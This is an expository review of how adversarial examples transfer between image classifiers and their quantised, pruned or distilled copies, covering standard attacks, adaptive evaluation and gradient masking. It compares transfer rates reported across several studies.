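# Transfer of adversarial examples between versions of a model, and testing input-squeezing defences against adaptive attackers

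## What adversarial examples, compressed models and adaptive attackers are

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image in the research literature, that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model that classified the original correctly gets the changed version wrong. For example, a firm might train an image classifier on its servers, storing each number in the model in 32 bits, and put a smaller copy with 8-bit numbers on its customers' phones. An attacker who obtained either model could alter images to fool it. The altered images transfer if they also fool the other model, and published measurements disagree about how often this happens.

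*A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement as the common life cycle of models on phones and cameras. A firm may need many copies, and the paper cites an estimate that Facebook's models run on more than 2,000 different chips. Engineers typically validate and debug only the original. The phone copy is easier for an attacker to obtain, since anyone can buy a phone. But some firms compress a publicly available model for their own products, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) points out. In that case the attacker has the full-size model and targets a compressed copy that he or she has never inspected.

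### Measuring the change

A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into numbers that sum to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as a changed input $x'$ that the model misclassifies and that satisfies $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the distortion and $\epsilon$ is a small limit fixed in advance. Some papers also count inputs that the model misclassified before any change, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. Here, an adversarial example must come from an input that the model originally classified correctly.

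An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class the attacker chose beforehand, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a bus. Targeted attacks are harder. An attacker can turn any targeted attack into an untargeted one by running it for every wrong class and keeping the result with the least distortion.

Three norms serve as measures of distortion, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images with pixel values between 0 and 1:

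- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that changed, by however much.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The three norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. On a 28-by-28 greyscale image, turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 in all three norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an $L_0$ of 784 and an $L_2$ of 2.8, but an $L_\infty$ of only 0.1. A claim that a model resists changes "up to 0.1" means little without the norm and the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

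### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In training, engineers use the gradient to adjust the weights (the numbers the model learns) so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss.

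The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Implementations then clip the result so it remains a valid image.

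Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. The model multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the step changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude of 0.05 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the sum changes by 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that they behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply.

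Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, iterate the step, in what they call the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\}$$

The attack takes many small steps of size $\alpha$. It recomputes the gradient before each step and afterwards limits each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, and their rule gives ten steps for $\epsilon = 8$.

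Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the name for the same procedure in optimisation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) run it from many random points within the permitted distance of the image. The loss ended at very similar values from 100,000 starts around the same image, and they conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better. The conjecture depends on the model having informative gradients, which some models lack.

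The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns the problem around. FGSM and PGD fix a distortion limit and push the loss as high as they can within it, whereas this attack looks for the smallest change that produces the error. In its $L_2$ form, for a target class $t$ and a change $\delta$, it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

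where $Z$ denotes the logits. The sentence version: find the smallest change after which the target class leads every other class by at least $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a binary search finds a small value of it that still yields an error.

The confidence parameter $\kappa$ matters a good deal for transfer. At $\kappa = 0$, the attack gains nothing by raising the target class's logit above the highest other logit, so the adversarial example sits at the source model's decision boundary. A second model with a slightly different boundary may well classify it correctly. A larger $\kappa$ moves the example further past the source model's boundary but requires more distortion. Logits have no common scale across networks, so a $\kappa$ of 20 can be a wide margin on one network and a modest one on another.

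The optimisation treats pixels as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack's changes can be so small that some stop working after rounding to these values. Carlini and Wagner count successes after rounding and, where necessary, repair the image by adjusting one pixel at a time.

### Compressed models

Developers compress models to fit them on hardware with limited memory. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) gives the example of a common microcontroller with at most 2 megabytes of permanent memory. One of the small networks in the study by Zhao and colleagues has 1.3 million weights, which take up 5.2 megabytes at 32 bits each. Storing them at 8 bits each reduces this to 1.3 megabytes, small enough to fit on the microcontroller.

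Quantisation means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Often it also covers the activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. Bernhard and colleagues use a rule from DoReFa-Net, a method for training low-precision networks. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and $n$ bits,

$$Q(x, n) = \frac{\mathrm{round}((2^n - 1)\,x)}{2^n - 1}$$

With $n = 2$ the permitted values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and $x = 0.4$ becomes $\mathrm{round}(1.2)/3 = 1/3$. With $n = 8$ there are 256 values, 1/255 apart, so no value moves by more than about 0.002. Values outside the range 0 to 1 need rescaling first. The numerator is a whole number that fits in $n$ bits, so a device can use integer arithmetic, which takes little compute, and rescale at the end. At the extreme, binary networks keep only two values, −1 and 1.

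Zhao and colleagues instead use a fixed-point format, which reserves some bits for the whole-number part of a value and the rest for the fraction. Values too large for the format are clipped to the largest value it can represent. Two "8-bit" models can therefore differ from their common original in different ways, one mostly by rounding and the other partly by clipping. In both cases, "8-bit" describes how the model's values are represented, not the 8 bits in which an image file stores a pixel.

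In post-training quantisation, engineers round the numbers in a finished model. In quantisation-aware training, they also round during training, so that the model learns weights that tolerate the rounding. This creates a difficulty because rounding is a step function, whose derivative is zero between the steps and undefined at them. Training computes gradients by multiplying derivatives layer after layer, so a single zero factor makes the whole product zero.

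The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds as normal on the forward pass, but the backward pass treats rounding as the identity, $Q(x) = x$, which has a derivative of 1. Bernhard and colleagues give a variant for binary weights that lets the gradient through only where the unrounded weight lies between −1 and 1.

An attacker may need the same estimator. If a model rounds only its weights, they are constants when an image arrives, and the gradient with respect to the pixels still exists. If the model also rounds activations or the image itself, the rounding happens between the pixels and the loss, so the exact gradient is zero. The estimator then gives the attacker a direction to move in, but it can be a poor substitute for the true gradient, a concern that Bernhard and colleagues repeat from earlier work.

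Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Zhao and colleagues write it as an element-wise multiplication $W' = W \odot M$, where the mask $M$ is 0 wherever a weight's magnitude is below a threshold and 1 elsewhere. Training then usually continues so that the remaining weights can compensate for the pruned ones. In the simplest scheme a pruned weight stays at zero, but Zhao and colleagues use one that lets it return if it grows large again.

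Distillation trains a new, smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student's weights need not resemble the teacher's, whereas a quantised copy keeps every weight close to its original value. (Defensive distillation, a proposed protection against adversarial examples, uses the same kind of training but keeps the network at its original size.) Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new data. Distilled, quantised and fine-tuned models are all model variants.

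### What the attacker holds and what the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, but may be able to send inputs and see the predicted class or even the probabilities. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a source model they can inspect and submits them to the target model. A source model that the attacker obtains or trains for this purpose is called a surrogate.

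The firm's attacker may have white-box access to the phone copy but have to rely on transfer to attack the server model. Hao and colleagues also consider an attacker who distils the phone copy into a 32-bit surrogate for the server model.

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that fool the target model, out of those that fool the source model, counting only images both models classify correctly without an attack. For example, if both models classify the same 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack fools the source model on 800 of those and the target on 600 of the 800, the transfer rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Many papers instead report adversarial accuracy, a model's accuracy on attacked inputs, where a lower figure means a more successful attack. The two measures are not interchangeable, because adversarial accuracy also counts as errors any images the model would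 have misclassified without an attack.

Whether an attacker knows about the defence is separate from whether they have access to the model's weights. A static attacker runs standard attacks without knowing that a defence is in place, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack for it. For example, the detector in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) simplifies an input and flags it if the model's prediction changes much. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that the model misclassifies both before and after the simplification.

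Carlini and colleagues argue that only an adaptive attacker provides a good test of a defence. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system must stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system, but the design itself does not qualify. They therefore regard resistance to a static attacker as a bare minimum that gives almost no evidence of what a determined opponent could do.

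The main reason is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. A rounding step in front of a network, for example, gives FGSM a gradient of zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged and its success rate drops to zero. A careless evaluator would conclude that the model is robust, even though the images that fool it still exist. An attacker can look for them with a different loss function or the straight-through estimator, by querying the model and watching how its output changes, or by transferring examples from a surrogate without the rounding step.

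### The discovery of transfer, 2013 to 2016

Transfer has been known since the modern study of adversarial examples began. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could fool every network they tried by making almost invisible changes to images. When they fed the changed images to other networks, some also fooled networks of a different design or networks trained on entirely separate data, so many of the errors were not accidents of a particular training run.

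Even then, transfer rates differed by direction. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial examples from a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a similar network with layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples from the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Random noise of greater average size caused no errors on either network, so the size of the adversarial changes alone did not explain the errors.

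Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples lay in rare "pockets" of the space of possible images. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues objected that scattered pockets would be unlikely to coincide across networks. In their linear account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and whether a change to an image works depends on its direction. Networks with the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another.

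As a test, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, a deliberately less linear kind of model, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that this leaves part of the transfer unexplained.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, turned the observation into a practical attack. They first trained five neural networks on separate portions of MNIST. At least 49% of the examples made on one network fooled any other, though each pixel could change by as much as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Transfer between different kinds of model varied widely, and a neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made on other kinds. They then attacked classifiers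 hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing what models they used. With 800 queries, they trained a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to imitate the hosted model, and made adversarial examples on the imitation. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of them and Google's 88.94%.

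## Measuring whether examples transfer between a model and its compressed versions

Published results conflict on whether holding a compressed copy of a model makes the model easier to attack. For 8-bit copies alone, the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from about one in ten to nearly all. A copy should help, because it does the same task as the target and often started from the target's own weights, whereas Papernot and colleagues attacked models they knew almost nothing about.

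### Three directions of attack

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three scenarios for a full-size model and the copies a firm compresses from it:

- In a direct attack, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the compressed model and uses them against the same model. This is the position of someone who buys the product and extracts the model from it.
- In a full-to-compressed attack, the attacker makes the examples on the full-size model and uses them against a compressed copy. This fits a firm that compresses a public model for its own devices.
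- In a compressed-to-full attack, the attacker makes the examples on the copy and uses them against the full-size model, which stays hidden on the firm's servers.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the compressed-to-full attack with an alarm company that puts a compressed intruder detector in its consumer cameras. An intelligence agency could buy a camera, find adversarial examples that fool its detector, and try them on government systems derived from the same full-size model. If the examples work on the full-size model, they may well work on its other compressed versions.

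A compressed copy might classify every transferred example correctly and still fail on examples made by attacking the copy directly. A firm that wants to know whether its phone model is safe from someone holding the phone therefore needs to test the model with a direct attack.

### Calculating the transfer rate

Suppose a full-size model and its compressed copy both classify the same 900 images correctly. An attack on the full-size model fools it on 810 of them, and 486 of those 810 also fool the copy. The transfer rate is 486 out of 810, or 60%. If none of the other 90 images fools the copy, the copy still classifies 414 of the 900 correctly, so its adversarial accuracy is 46%.

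Now suppose the evaluator uses a weaker attack that fools the full-size model on only 450 images, 405 of which also fool the copy. The transfer rate rises to 90%, but the copy's adversarial accuracy also rises, to 55%. The accuracy rose because the attack was less effective on the full-size model, but someone who saw only the accuracy would think the copy had become harder to fool.

This matters because most of the studies below report adversarial accuracy and give no transfer rate. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the accuracies of the source and the target on clean images, and $A'_s$ and $A'_t$ their accuracies on the attacked ones, a rough transfer rate is

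$$r \approx \frac{1 - A'_t / A_t}{1 - A'_s / A_s}$$

The numerator is the share of the target's correct answers that become wrong under attack, and the denominator is the same share for the source. For the 900 images above, this gives 0.54 / 0.90, or 60%, as it should. In practice the estimate is approximate, because it assumes that the two models get mostly the same images right and that images which fail to fool the source rarely fool the target.

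Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, use a different ratio, which they call transfer efficiency. If the target's accuracy is $A_t$ on clean inputs, $T$ on transferred examples and $D$ under a direct attack, the ratio is

$$\frac{A_t - T}{A_t - D}$$

The ratio divides the damage from transferred examples by the damage from a direct attack on the target. A value of 1 means that examples made on the other model do as much damage as the direct attack. The ratio is reliable only if the direct attack is a good one. If the direct attack is broken, for instance because the target's gradients are useless, the denominator shrinks and the ratio can rise far above 1.

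Sampling error also limits how finely we can compare rates. With 810 examples, a measured rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 percentage points either way. That interval accounts only for the choice of images. Retraining the same network from a different random start may change the rate by more than this.

### What to compare the rate with

We can't tell whether a seemingly high transfer rate between a model and its compressed copy, such as 60%, is informative about compression until we know how often the same examples would fool another model for some other reason. Three checks test for this.

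One control is to add random noise to the same images, with the same amount of distortion as the adversarial examples, and count how many the target model gets wrong. If the noise causes nearly as many errors as the adversarial examples, the target is just sensitive to disturbance in general. Szegedy and colleagues found noise much less harmful than adversarial changes.

Another useful comparison is with a second full-size model, trained from scratch for the same task with different random starting weights. Zhao and colleagues tested transfer to such a model using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the model as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary until the prediction changes. Only 7% of the examples transferred between two versions of LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, compared with 60% for CifarNet, which sorts colour photographs into ten classes.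 A 60% transfer rate to a compressed model would therefore be high for LeNet5 but ordinary for CifarNet.

The third check is for images on which a model and its copy disagree before any attack. Comparing their accuracies misses most of these disagreements. Hao and colleagues found a gap of about 2 points in accuracy between ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and its compressed copy, yet the two models disagreed on 8.1% of images. On 1,000 images that is 81 disagreements, while the accuracy gap alone would account for only about 20. If the evaluator starts from every image the original classifies correctly, some will be images that the copy already gets wrong, and these will count as transferred adversarial examples even though the attack didn't cause the copy's mistake. Restricting the test to images that both models get right removes them.

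### Copies that keep the original's weights

Zhao and colleagues compressed LeNet5 and CifarNet by pruning and by fixed-point quantisation of weights and activations, then retrained each copy for at least 300 passes over the training data. They attacked with DeepFool and two iterative gradient attacks, one of which was essentially BIM. They chose these attacks because they considered them among the least transferable, so the results should be a lower bound on transfer.

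Zhao and colleagues published their results as plots, without tables. Transfer between the full-size model and its quantised copies hardly changed at precisions above 8 bits, and became slightly harder in both directions at 4 bits. Examples made on the full-size model remained effective against moderately pruned copies. The pruned copies resisted these examples best at the point where further pruning would start to reduce accuracy on clean images, but Zhao and colleagues describe the protection as limited even there.

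They contradict themselves about examples made on heavily pruned models. In the conclusion they write that these examples work well against the full-size model. In the introduction and results section they write that the examples did not fool it, and their description of the plots supports this. The heavily pruned models had also lost much of their accuracy on clean images, so most firms would not ship them.

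Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruning on larger networks in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*. They trained four standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and removed 10% to 50% of each network's filters. (A filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern across the whole image, so removing filters makes the network smaller and faster without special hardware.) They started each pruned copy from the original's weights and fine-tuned it after each pruning step.

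Pruning up to half the filters gave essentially no protection against PGD examples made on the original network. These examples cut the original ResNet50's accuracy to 7.8% and that of its pruned copies to between 7.1% and 8.3%. When Vora and colleagues ranked filters by their $L_2$ norm, MobileNet's pruned copies kept between 4.1% and 6.7% accuracy, less than the original's 7.4%.

Two results in this study are odd. The Carlini and Wagner attack, run with a software library's default settings, barely fooled the original models, lowering their accuracy from 78–83% to 67–72%. The pruned copies scored about the same, but examples that mostly fail on the source model cannot show much about transfer. The second odd result came from a different rule for choosing which filters to remove, under which the most lightly pruned copies of two networks looked more resistant. A MobileNet copy with 10% of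 its filters removed kept 18.3% accuracy under PGD, while one with 20% removed kept only 4.6%. It is hard to see why removing 10% of the filters would help when removing 20% does not, so the difference seems more likely to come from chance variation between fine-tuning runs. That is a reason to compress a model several times before trusting a gap of ten points.

Rehman and Shafique repeated their training with three random seeds for each of nine people. Their models use electrical brain signals (EEG) from 22 electrodes, rather than images, to predict which of four movements a person is imagining. The task is difficult, and the full-size models are right only about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The study is still useful here because it compares several compression methods under the same attack, PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts.

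Adversarial examples transferred almost fully between the original networks and their 8-bit copies. Examples made on EEGNet, one of the two networks, reduced its 8-bit copy's accuracy to 22.78%, compared with 22.57% for a direct attack on the copy. Transfer efficiency for post-training quantisation was between 0.979 and 0.997 across both networks and both directions. For quantisation-aware training, which Rehman and Shafique tested only on EEGNet, it was 0.995 and 0.997.

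Pruning half the weights lowered the efficiency to between 0.897 and 0.963. The drop appeared for all nine people, on both networks and in both directions, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to rely on as a defence. For EEGNet, an efficiency of 0.963 means that an attack built on the full-size model lowers the pruned copy's accuracy by about 1.3 points less than an attack built on the pruned copy itself.

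These experiments simulated the 8-bit copies by adding rounding steps to ordinary arithmetic, so that an attacker could compute gradients. To see whether the simulation matched a real device, Rehman and Shafique also ran the post-training quantised models on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running neural networks. The device and the simulation gave the same prediction for 95% to 98% of inputs, attacked or clean. This check used one seed and did not include the pruned models, and the device kept some layers at 32 bits.

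### Copies that were trained separately

Bernhard and colleagues, by contrast, describe transfer between full-precision and quantised networks as poor. For both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they trained one 32-bit network and several quantised networks with 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits. They rounded only the weights in half of the quantised networks, and both the weights and activations in the other half. They describe training each network and mention no shared starting weights, so the quantised networks appear to have been trained separately rather than copied from the 32-bit one.

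On CIFAR-10, BIM examples made on the 32-bit network cut its accuracy from 89% to 7%. On the same examples, networks with weights and activations quantised to 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits had accuracies of 64%, 32%, 38% and 26%. On SVHN, the quantised networks' accuracies were 71%, 54%, 55% and 53%.

These results convert to transfer rates of roughly 69%, 62% and 76% for the 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks on CIFAR-10. Those rates are not clearly poor, since Zhao and colleagues measured 60% between two full-precision CifarNets with different starting weights. The comparison is loose because the attacks and networks differ, but the results can be explained without quantisation blocking any transfer. Bernhard and colleagues trained only one 32-bit network per dataset, so they had no full-precision pair to use as a control.

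Transfer from the compressed network to the 32-bit network was sometimes even higher. BIM examples made on the network with 1-bit weights and unrounded activations cut the 32-bit network's accuracy to 20%, a transfer rate of roughly 84%.

The exception is the network with 1-bit weights and activations. Very few adversarial examples transferred to or from it. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, cut this network's own accuracy from 79% to 16%, but the resulting examples cut the 32-bit network's accuracy only from 89% to 81%. Since the attack worked on the source network, the small drop on the 32-bit network reflects poor transfer rather than a weak attack.

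In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) come closest to directly comparing models that share weights with models trained separately. They studied universal perturbations, where the attacker can compute a single change in advance and add it to every image. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. They measured the share of all images that the model then misclassified, including those it already got wrong without the change.

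Their source model was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, again on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They pruned it in two ways. In post-training pruning, they removed the 30% least active units from one block of the trained network and fine-tuned the rest. In soft filter pruning, they repeatedly set 10% of the filters in each layer to zero during training.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on the networks pruned after training did as much damage to the full-size model as perturbations made on that model itself. Perturbations made on the network pruned during training did about half as much. In their abstract, Matachana and colleagues call transfer between pruned and full models limited, but their results support this only for pruning during training.

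On SVHN, the network pruned during training was almost as accurate on clean images as the full-size model (96.8% against 97.3%), yet it resisted perturbations from the other models better than they resisted each other's. Lower accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain its resistance there, though it might on CIFAR-10, where it scored 79.5% against 94.0%. The resistance was stronger when Matachana and colleagues also altered the training images by blending pairs of them or blanking out a square. They say the difference arises because pruning during training changes which features the network learns. Separate training might produce the same difference without any pruning, but they did not train a second full-size ResNet-18 to check this.

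### An 8-bit copy that seemed to resist

*David and Goliath* (Costa and Pinto, 2024) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the others. Costa and Pinto studied models for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in household devices, and quantised each finished model to 16 and 8 bits. The copies shared the original's weights and were almost as accurate, at 88.2% and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against 88.3% for the original. Earlier results suggest that adversarial examples should have transferred well.

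How well the examples transferred to the 8-bit copy depended on the attack. The version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that limits $L_\infty$ distortion left the copy with 5.6% accuracy, and AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks, left it with 9.8%. DeepFool left it with 78.4% and the $L_2$ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack with 75.7%, although both had reduced the original model's accuracy to below 7%. The rough transfer rate ranged from 11% to 97% across the four attacks, with the same model, copy and images.

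Examples from DeepFool and the $L_2$ attack lie only just across the original model's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary is enough for many of them to be classified correctly. Even the 16-bit copy, which is nearly identical to the original, classified 46.1% of the DeepFool examples correctly.

The 8-bit figures may also reflect the rounding of the images, because Costa and Pinto converted the examples to 8 bits before giving them to the 8-bit copy. The distortions they report for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 average about 0.001 per changed pixel value, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. That is roughly a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so rounding would erase many of the changes. For the $L_\infty$ attack, the average is slightly more than one step. Feeding the rounded images back to the original model would separate the effect of the copy from the effect of rounding,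 but their transfer table has no row for this test.

This probably does not explain everything, because DeepFool's average change per pixel value was just as small on a set of coffee-leaf photographs, yet the attack cut the 8-bit copy's accuracy from 97% to 40.6%.

### Why the studies disagree

The table gives full-to-compressed results for the studies that report accuracies. The percentages are accuracy on clean images followed by accuracy on attacked ones, and the last column applies the rough formula above. The data are CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset.

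| Study | Compressed model | Attack | Full-size model | Compressed model's accuracy | Rough transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vora and colleagues | ResNet50, half the filters pruned, fine-tuned from the original | PGD | 78.1% → 7.8% | 70.4% → 8.3% | 98% |
| Rehman and Shafique | EEGNet (brain signals), 8-bit, quantised after training | PGD | 57.4% → 22.8% | 57.4% → 22.8% | 100% |
| Costa and Pinto | 8-bit, quantised after training | AutoAttack | 88.3% → 7.1% | 87.5% → 9.8% | 97% |
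| Costa and Pinto | 8-bit, quantised after training | Carlini and Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 88.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 5.6% | 94% |
| Costa and Pinto | 8-bit, quantised after training | Carlini and Wagner, $L_2$ | 88.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 75.7% | 13% |
| Costa and Pinto | 8-bit, quantised after training | DeepFool | 88.3% → 6.6% | 87.5% → 78.4% | 11% |
| Bernhard and colleagues | 4-bit weights and activations, apparently trained separately | BIM | 89% → 7% | 88% → 26% | 76% |
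| Bernhard and colleagues | 1-bit weights only, apparently trained separately | BIM | 89% → 7% | 88% → 28% | 74% |
| Bernhard and colleagues | 1-bit weights and activations, apparently trained separately | BIM | 89% → 7% | 79% → 64% | 21% |
| Bernhard and colleagues | SVHN, 4-bit weights and activations, apparently trained separately | BIM | 96% → 5% | 95% → 53% | 47% |

The number of bits used for the weights explains little of a network's resistance to adversarial examples. When Bernhard and colleagues rounded only the weights, the 1-bit network kept 28% accuracy under BIM and the 4-bit network kept 27%. On SVHN, the 1-bit network did slightly worse, with 50% accuracy compared with 54%. If coarse rounding of the weights stopped the examples, the 1-bit network should have resisted them much better than the 4-bit one.

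Rounding the activations makes a large difference only at 1 bit. On CIFAR-10, networks with and without rounded activations scored within a point of each other at 2 and 4 bits, and 9 points apart at 3 bits. At 1 bit, rounding the activations as well raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 64%. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 9 points, so this network computes something noticeably different from the others and unsurprisingly shares few adversarial examples with them.

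The results correspond more closely to whether the compressed model inherits the original's weights. Vora and colleagues and Rehman and Shafique tested copies that did, and found PGD transfer rates close to 100% with half the weights or filters removed or with 8-bit numbers. Bernhard and colleagues apparently trained their networks separately, and found PGD transfer rates of 62% to 76% on CIFAR-10 above 1 bit. Matachana and colleagues found the same split between pruning after training and pruning during it. Quantisation-aware training does not by itself prevent transfer, since Rehman and Shafique fine-tuned their quantisation-aware copy from the original's weights and found an efficiency of at least 0.995.

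None of these studies varied only the starting weights, though. The networks with the lowest precision are also the ones that seem to have been trained separately, so some of the apparent effect of separate training could be due to using 4 bits or fewer. An easy experiment to fill this gap would be to train two full-size models from different starting weights, compress each, and measure transfer among all four. If inheritance is the main factor, examples should transfer easily from each model to its own compressed copy, and less easily to the other model and that model's copy.

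The choice of attack matters at least as much for transfer as the compression does. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit copy shows this most clearly, but Bernhard and colleagues' data show it too. On SVHN, BIM examples left their 4-bit network at 53% accuracy, while the Carlini and Wagner attack left it at 23% after they raised its confidence parameter to suit transfer. The Carlini and Wagner examples had a smaller $L_2$ distortion than the BIM ones, 0.92 against 1.16, but changed some pixels by up to 0.11, whereas BIM was limited to 0.03. Against the 4-bit network on CIFAR-10, the Carlini and Wagner attack with the same tuning did no better than BIM.

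The dataset can affect transfer as much as compression does. The two uncompressed networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from different starting weights shared 7% of DeepFool examples on handwritten digits and 60% on photographs. Bernhard and colleagues found rates of roughly 76% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on SVHN for the same 4-bit design and the same attack. A rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. All the image models in these studies are also small by current standards, and most of the images are 32 pixels on a side.

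A firm that quantises a finished model to 8 bits, or prunes it moderately and fine-tunes it, should expect most adversarial examples to transfer in both directions, unless the attacker has chosen examples that only just fool the model they were made on. The evidence is weaker for networks trained from scratch at 4 bits or fewer. Transfer to and from these networks is less complete, so some examples would fail if the attacker had only the full-size model.

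### Checking against a direct attack

Even when examples don't transfer to a compressed model, an attacker who can inspect the model may find it just as easy to fool. Bernhard and colleagues attacked each of their quantised networks directly with the Carlini and Wagner attack, using the straight-through estimator. On CIFAR-10, the networks with rounded weights and activations kept only 5% to 11% accuracy, including the fully 1-bit network, which had kept 64% against the transferred examples. Rehman and Shafique found direct PGD about equally effective on all the EEGNet models that had kept their clean accuracy, leaving each with 22% to 24% accuracy.

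Over-compression can make the direct figures misleading. When Rehman and Shafique pruned 70% of EEGNet's weights, its accuracy under PGD was 24.0%, slightly higher than the original's 22.8%. But pruning had already cut its accuracy on clean inputs to 26.0%, close to guessing, so the attack had little accuracy left to remove.

Running both tests also reveals faults in the direct attack. An attacker with full access to a model can always try the transferred examples as well, so the best direct attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one within the same distortion limit. When a transferred example does better, the direct attack has missed something. This happened in several of the studies:

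- Costa and Pinto attacked their 8-bit CIFAR-10 model directly with Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, and it kept 82.3% accuracy. When they ran the same attack on the 32-bit original and transferred the results, the 8-bit model kept only 29.9%.
- Matachana and colleagues found that their quantised CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 54% to 63% of images under universal perturbations made on those networks, but at least 67% under perturbations made on the full-size model or on the networks pruned after training.
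- Bernhard and colleagues found that direct BIM left the fully 1-bit network at 66% accuracy and transferred BIM left it at 64%. The gap is too small to mean much by itself, but the Carlini and Wagner attack's 11% confirms that BIM was failing.

All three groups attribute the pattern to gradient masking. If Costa and Pinto had run only the direct Square Attack, the 8-bit model would have appeared almost immune.

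A direct attack can also succeed on a compressed model but need larger changes to the image. Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted class, reduced Costa and Pinto's 32-bit and 8-bit CIFAR-10 models to similar accuracies, 7.7% and 6.5%, but its average $L_2$ distortion was 1.38 on the 8-bit model and 0.19 on the 32-bit model. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves images further from the decision boundary. The attack may also be worse at finding the nearest boundary when the model's output changes in steps, and the measured distortion is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work.

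Studies that run only direct attacks do not resolve this ambiguity. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, attacked pruned, distilled and 8-bit versions of several ResNets, making a new set of adversarial examples for each model. They conclude that 8-bit quantisation after training preserves robustness better than pruning or distillation. But the software they used for quantised models did not support backpropagation, so they ran three attacks on those models and seven on the others. They also did not test whether examples made on the original ResNets would have fooled the 8-bit copies, though Rehman and Shafique's results suggest that these examples might well have.

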